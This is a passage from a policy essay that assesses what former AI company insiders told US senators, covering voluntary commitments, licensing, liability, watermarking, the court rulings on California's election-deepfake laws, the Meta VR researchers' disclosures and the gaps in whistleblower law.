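That was too harsh. An MIT Technology Review article that he attached to his testimony found better testing and watermarking, though no meaningful gains in transparency or accountability. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those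 zeros may reflect secrecy rather than poor security, but a promise is of little use to the public if outsiders cannot check it.

Other promises had a similar record. In February 2024 companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI in elections. Senator Mark Warner later wrote to all 27 signatories to ask what they had done, and he told the Intelligence Committee that some had replied in detail and others had not replied. Harris also described companies that had signed principles against the use of child sexual abuse material in AI. Even so, an image generator had stayed online for months after researchers exposed what was in its training data, and Harris criticized Hugging Face for hosting copies of it. The generator's developer removed the main copy only around the time Harris contacted the company for an article.

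The White House turned to voluntary commitments again on September 29, 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines and auditors address part of Harris's objection because they make broken promises easier to notice. But companies face no legal penalty for breaking these promises, and the first deadline has not yet passed.

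### Licensing and liability

Harris told the senators that they did not need a single perfect solution, because the framework Blumenthal and Hawley had published in September 2023 already contained most of what he wanted. It would create an independent body to oversee companies developing high-risk AI, make those companies liable for harm, and require them to get a license and to disclose when people are dealing with AI.

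Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris compared it with licensing in law and medicine, where people who violate their profession's code can lose the right to practice. When Kennedy asked what the code for AI would contain, Harris suggested that systems should not harm people, discriminate against them or give them incorrect advice that hurts them. Kennedy then asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce this, and Harris mentioned a law professor's proposal to make AI engineers liable for malpractice.

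Kennedy had found a weakness in Harris's case for licensing. Harris had moved from licensing companies, as the framework proposed, to licensing engineers, which is a very different scheme. And a regulator could test almost nothing under a rule that AI must not harm people. A workable license would need specific conditions, such as passing a security audit before training a model above a certain size. It would also need expert staff, whom Harris acknowledged the government struggles to hire. Another drawback, which he did not discuss, is that licensing favors companies that can afford lawyers. That may be one reason Sam Altman had proposed it to the same subcommittee in 2023.

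Kennedy seemed more interested in liability, which lets injured people enforce the rules in court, and asked why existing law was inadequate. Toner answered that it was unclear who should pay when an AI system causes harm, since one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third sell it. She added that lawsuits over faulty software had not set an encouraging precedent. Courts have since shown that existing law can apply in some cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they work badly when victims cannot show which system caused it.

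### Labels, watermarks and fingerprints

Harris's other essential remedy was provenance data, which Kennedy made him explain one piece at a time. The simplest form is a visible label, which anyone can read but also crop out. A hidden watermark, which is harder to remove, is a pattern that software adds to the pixels of an image, or to sound or text, and that other software can detect. A fingerprint database does not have to change the file. Software computes an identifier from the image and stores it, and a platform can compare new uploads with the stored identifiers. Platforms already use this method to find known child abuse images and terrorist material.

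Kennedy asked about hidden watermarks, "What good does that do in terms of a consumer?" Harris replied that they were difficult to remove, which did not quite answer the question. A hidden watermark helps an ordinary viewer only if a platform checks for it and shows a label. Clegg described such a system at Meta, which adds visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata to realistic images made with its own AI, and labels uploads that carry industry-standard signals.

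The larger difficulty is that only honest people will use these tools. Clegg said that Russian networks would not introduce the signals, and Warner added, "They're not going to put the watermark on." A missing watermark therefore does not show that an image is real. Provenance data may be more useful for proving that something is genuine. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the committee that the Republican National Convention had attached credentials to more than 4,000 of its images to protect them from distortion.

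California acted on this remedy within days of the hearing. A law called SB 942 requires large generative AI providers to offer visible labels, embed hidden disclosures and supply a free detection tool, although legislators later postponed its start to August 2026.

### What happened to the framework in Congress

Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly." Congress did not pass the framework, and its parts reappeared in separate bills. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing program before deploying them. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI products.

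*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three later proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the licensing Harris wanted. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is further from what he asked for because it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet. None of the three is law, so Harris's main federal remedies are still proposals more than two years after the hearing.

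Congress did pass one binding rule on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Regulating deepfakes of politicians is legally much harder, as lawmakers in California soon found.

### California's election-deepfake laws in court

On the day of the hearing, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two bills Harris had helped draft. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes after users reported them. AB 2839 allowed candidates, election officials and recipients of such deepfakes to sue anyone who knowingly distributed them with malice in the months around an election.

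An example Smith gave the Intelligence Committee shows why speed matters. A fake recording of a Slovak party leader appeared two days before the country's 2023 election, leaving little time to expose it. But at the same hearing Senator Tom Cotton accused California of "criminalizing and censoring core political speech," and asked whether companies would have people arrested over AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump with ducks and geese. The laws relied on civil lawsuits, so nobody faced arrest under them. Cotton also asked a better question, which was who would decide which fakes were playful and which were misinformation.

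Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice, sued almost immediately. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections but thought California could respond in ways that restricted less speech, such as by answering false claims with true ones. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

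Musk's company X challenged AB 2655, and the satirical website the Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble joined the litigation. Mendez ruled against that law in August 2025 too, but for a different reason. He found that California's removal duty was overridden by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally bars treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. He did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech.

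Congress has more room to respond to the ruling on AB 2655 than to the one on AB 2839. Harris had told Blumenthal that California's budget and small agencies held it back, but Section 230 was a bigger obstacle for AB 2655, and Congress can amend that law. It cannot legislate around the First Amendment, the basis of the AB 2839 ruling. Senator Klobuchar said at the hearing that her federal ban on candidate deepfakes would not cover satire, for constitutional reasons. AB 2839 also exempted satire, but only if it carried a label, and Mendez objected because the label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

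## What former employees can add to public debate, and what limits them

The senators heard both Harris and Saunders as insiders. Saunders could describe the holes in OpenAI's security only because he had worked there, but Harris could have given most of his advice on deepfake law without having worked at Facebook.

### Facts, explanations and advice

Former insiders can offer undisclosed facts, explanations of how a company makes decisions, and expert advice on law. Saunders made a factual claim when he said that he or hundreds of colleagues could have stolen GPT-4. Access logs, security reviews or testimony from other engineers could settle whether it is true, and Congress can subpoena all of these.

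The public can't check the claim directly because Saunders gave no dates or technical details, but other accounts give it some support. The New York Times had reported two months earlier that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, had also warned its board in writing that security was inadequate. Both accounts make the flaws Saunders described easier to believe, but neither confirms them.

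Mitchell and Harris mostly offered explanations, such as why safety work rarely earns a promotion. People from other companies gave similar accounts, which is one way to check those explanations. According to Hendrix, Saunders said that OpenAI would tell customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do. Toner had heard across the industry of safety teams that received a product a couple of weeks before launch. Still, each witness had seen only part of a large company, and promotion records from Google and Meta would be a better test than recollections.

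People can check advice on law without inside access. An engineer or lawyer from outside the industry may be better able to judge whether watermarks work or whether a licensing agency could find staff. But insiders have an advantage in predicting how companies will get around a rule, as Mitchell did when she warned that a company might disclose only a small part of its training data.

### The Meta researchers who brought documents

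On September 9, 2025, the same subcommittee heard two former insiders with much more to disclose. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets. They accused the company of suppressing its researchers' findings and gave the senators internal documents. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) also credits five other current and former Meta researchers who took part in the disclosure.

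One of Sattizahn's surveys found that 44% of headset users had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. The harms included rudeness, reported by 39%, and physical sexual advances, reported by 14%. Among women, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men. He says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to have.

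The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the official record of the hearing, contains Sattizahn's most serious allegation. He said that during an interview at a family's home in Germany, a boy reported that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, aged about eight or nine, through the headset, and that Meta told the researchers to delete their recordings and notes. Savage described a project to work out headset users' real ages, which had a budget of more than $1 million and the approval of Meta's chief technology officer. She said the company canceled it without explanation.

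Blumenthal also described messages from a Washington Post investigation. A Meta lawyer had advised a researcher to phrase a question so that participants would not volunteer information about users under 13. When the researcher said he had not directly asked adults whether their children used the devices, the lawyer replied, "Okay. That's great." Messages like these are far harder for a company to dismiss than a former employee's memory.

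Some of the researchers' other evidence was weaker. Savage estimated that any child in a social virtual reality space would meet something very inappropriate, but she based this on her own visits and reports from families because Meta had not let her measure it. Sattizahn applied a survey result of 0.16% to about a billion shoppers to estimate 1.6 million reports a month of threats or assaults linked to Facebook Marketplace. With a share that small, careless answers from a few respondents could produce much of the total.

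Meta told the Post that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed to more than 180 studies on subjects including harm to young people, but the number of studies doesn't show whether lawyers altered some of them, as alleged. Nobody from Meta testified, and Blumenthal said he and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who now chaired the subcommittee, would write to Meta to demand its research and research policies.

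Eleven months later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children, including daily time limits, to settle claims by 47 states, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states had sued in 2023, so Sattizahn and Savage did not start the case. Earlier insiders had more to do with it. The states' investigation followed Wall Street Journal reports based on documents Frances Haugen took from Facebook. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified at the trial that the company put user numbers ahead of child safety, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*.

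A trial tests such evidence better than a hearing does, because the company's lawyers can cross-examine the witness and its executives have to answer too. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending Meta's record on the stand when the settlement ended the trial. Sattizahn has continued to speak publicly about Meta, including in *Former Meta employee on company's settlement* (Martínez, 2026), an interview about the company's new teen safety features.

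Disclosure can also make later disclosures harder. Both researchers said that Meta tightened its control over research after Haugen came forward. Sattizahn said that managers had openly discussed reviews with Mark Zuckerberg before 2021, but afterwards avoided leaving a record of what Zuckerberg had seen. When asked, Sattizahn said he would take the job again and would take "even better documentation."

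### Why the 2024 witnesses could say less

Toner told the senators that she could answer only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She disclosed little new, and her main examples from OpenAI had already appeared in the press, but she could confirm that they mattered and explain why.

Saunders had faced a harsher restriction. He said OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. After the press exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from them. Otherwise, Saunders might have had to choose between keeping his equity and testifying.

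Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Mitchell had been out of Google for three and a half years by the hearing, so she was not there when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Google hurried to respond. Harris attached a New York Times article about that period to his testimony. It reported that Google's top lawyer had presented a "green lane" for faster safety approvals, and it drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers across the industry. The reporters had better evidence on this subject than Mitchell did. Even Saunders, who had left OpenAI only seven months before the hearing, could not say whether the company had since fixed its security.

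The subcommittee had also chosen critics, and it did not hear from the companies or from employees who thought their company handled safety well. Toner partly balanced this by praising OpenAI's framework for testing dangerous abilities, but nobody from Google was there to dispute Mitchell's account of its culture. Similarly, when Sam Altman testified in 2023, no former employee testified alongside him to dispute his account.

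Maria Farrell, a writer on technology policy, raised a different objection to such witnesses in her 2020 essay *The Prodigal Techbro*. She argued that technology workers who repent win attention and authority, while activists who saw the harm earlier and never took the salaries struggle to be heard. For example, former insiders discussed harmful material in training data with the senators, but outsiders had found examples of it. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues reported that LAION-400M, a public collection of links to images, included links to pornographic and racist material. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child abuse images in its larger successor, LAION-5B.

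Outsiders could study those collections because they were public, but no outsider could have tested OpenAI's access controls or known about the deleted interview in Germany. Farrell's description also fits Mitchell poorly, since she co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" while she worked at Google and had lost her job by the time it came out. Nor does it fit Harris well, since he spent his years at Facebook on teams meant to reduce harm. Farrell's argument is a good reason to invite outsiders as well, particularly on questions that anyone can investigate.

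### Stable Diffusion 1.5

A former insider's new employer can matter as much as the old one. Harris criticized Mitchell's new employer, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in front of her.

Harris's example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on data from LAION-5B. Stanford researchers had found more than 3,000 suspected child abuse images through that collection, and outside organizations had confirmed about 1,000. According to Hendrix, Harris said that after the company Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face, users uploaded dozens more copies. Harris, who had worked on content moderation, asked why any site would still accept a file with that name.

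Mitchell said she had not been aware of this and offered to follow up. She then said that a researcher who searches for child abuse images to remove them may break the law by looking at them. That is an obstacle to cleaning a dataset, but Harris was asking for something much easier. Hugging Face already knew the name of the model and could recognize exact copies by their digital fingerprints, although altered versions would be harder to catch.

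Mitchell's answer seems candid, and it shows that a company insider may know less about a problem than an outsider who has studied it. Her colleagues in moderation might have known more. Her position also gave her useful knowledge, because she had helped build the controls she later recommended.

When Blumenthal asked about open source AI, Mitchell said that openness is a matter of degree. Hugging Face can require people to give personal information or show a training certificate before they download a model or dataset. Developers could choose the level of access according to the harm they foresee.

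Harris preferred the term "open weights" for models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer releases such models, he said, "you never get them back." He wanted no exemption for open weights in any AI law, and warned that companies had pushed hard for a full exemption in Europe. The European Union's AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risks.

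The two positions are partly compatible, since a law could cover open models and accept gated access as one way to comply. But gating stops working once someone with access shares the files. In early 2023, while Harris was still at Meta, the company offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and copies were circulating freely within about a week.

Harris's rule also has a problem, because a developer whose model is on thousands of private computers cannot perform some duties that suit a company running a chatbot, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a dangerous version. Imposing those duties on every developer would in effect ban open weights, including models that outside researchers need for safety experiments. Lawmakers would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify such a ban, and neither witness proposed a threshold.

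Hugging Face was still hosting a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2025, labeled as a mirror of the version Runway had deleted. There are arguments for leaving it up, since the model has many lawful uses and deletion would not recall the copies people already have. But Stanford had recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing versions without added safeguards, which would at least have made them harder to find. If Mitchell and Harris followed up, neither appears to have described the result publicly.

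### How much the witnesses' agreement is worth

Despite this dispute, the four witnesses stressed how much they agreed. Harris said he had "almost no disagreement" on policy with researchers who feared human extinction. Mitchell wrote that people worried about current harm and those worried about existential risk need largely the same solutions.

A policy that would help against both biased software and a dangerous future system is a safer choice than one that depends on a single forecast. Toner made this case for her proposals, saying they would be useful whether or not very powerful AI arrived soon.

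But the four witnesses were not independent judges, because the same subcommittee had picked them all and its leaders had already published the framework that Harris and Saunders endorsed. When Harris recommended it, Senator Dick Durbin replied, "I was hoping you would say that."

The witnesses also agreed less on details. Harris wanted licensing, which was not among the six measures Toner listed. Saunders favored adding requirements once tests showed that a system had dangerous abilities, while Mitchell wanted companies to document likely harms before developing any large system they meant to deploy. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) credits Toner, Saunders and Mitchell, but not Harris, with calling for whistleblower protections in their opening statements.

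All four witnesses wanted companies to disclose more and outsiders to check what they disclosed, so their agreement supports those ideas best and is much weaker evidence for licensing. Nobody on the panel represented the small developers who might struggle to pay for these measures.

### Anonymous accounts from current staff

Current employees can sometimes give reporters more recent information than former employees can. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

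These employees know about systems that no former insider has seen. But readers cannot tell how many people "many" refers to, or whether those people studied the test results themselves or heard about them from colleagues. Senators cannot question them under oath. Some caution is also warranted because talk of a model too powerful to release can make a company look impressive. However, the companies' replies make the report more credible. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

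A regulator can use anonymous accounts like these to decide where to look, and named witnesses with documents can then help establish what happened. For that to work, employees need a safe way to reach the regulator.

### The gap in whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report suspected lawbreaking. Toner pointed out that many worrying practices in AI are legal, so an employee who reports one may have no protection. The employee might have to guess whether a safety problem is financial enough to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Saunders wanted protection to cover serious risks to society as well as crimes, and he wanted employees to have a government contact who would understand their reports. Princeton CITP adds that such protection is especially useful while regulation lags, because it lets officials learn about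 practices the law does not yet forbid.

Mitchell went further and called existing protections "virtually meaningless, as far as I can understand." Most American employers can fire people without giving a reason, which makes retaliation hard to prove. For example, according to Senator Chuck Grassley in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Sattizahn received a good performance review from Meta in March 2023 and raised concerns about children's privacy that October. Meta fired him six months later. The timing is suspicious but does not establish the motive.

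Mitchell overgeneralized about the law. The SEC pays large rewards to people who expose securities fraud, and its rules forbid agreements that stop employees from reporting to it. Her description is more accurate for an engineer whose only complaint is that a legal product is dangerous.

Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, which is close to what Saunders described. Employees could not sign these rights away. As of December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

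Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of the largest AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The protection might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed a danger, or someone in Mitchell's old job who found that a model failed women or Black users.

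The European Union still limits whistleblower protection to reports of lawbreaking, but its AI Act has made more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. For example, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who says a company skipped this work is reporting a breach. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the Act, though they probably offer little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco.
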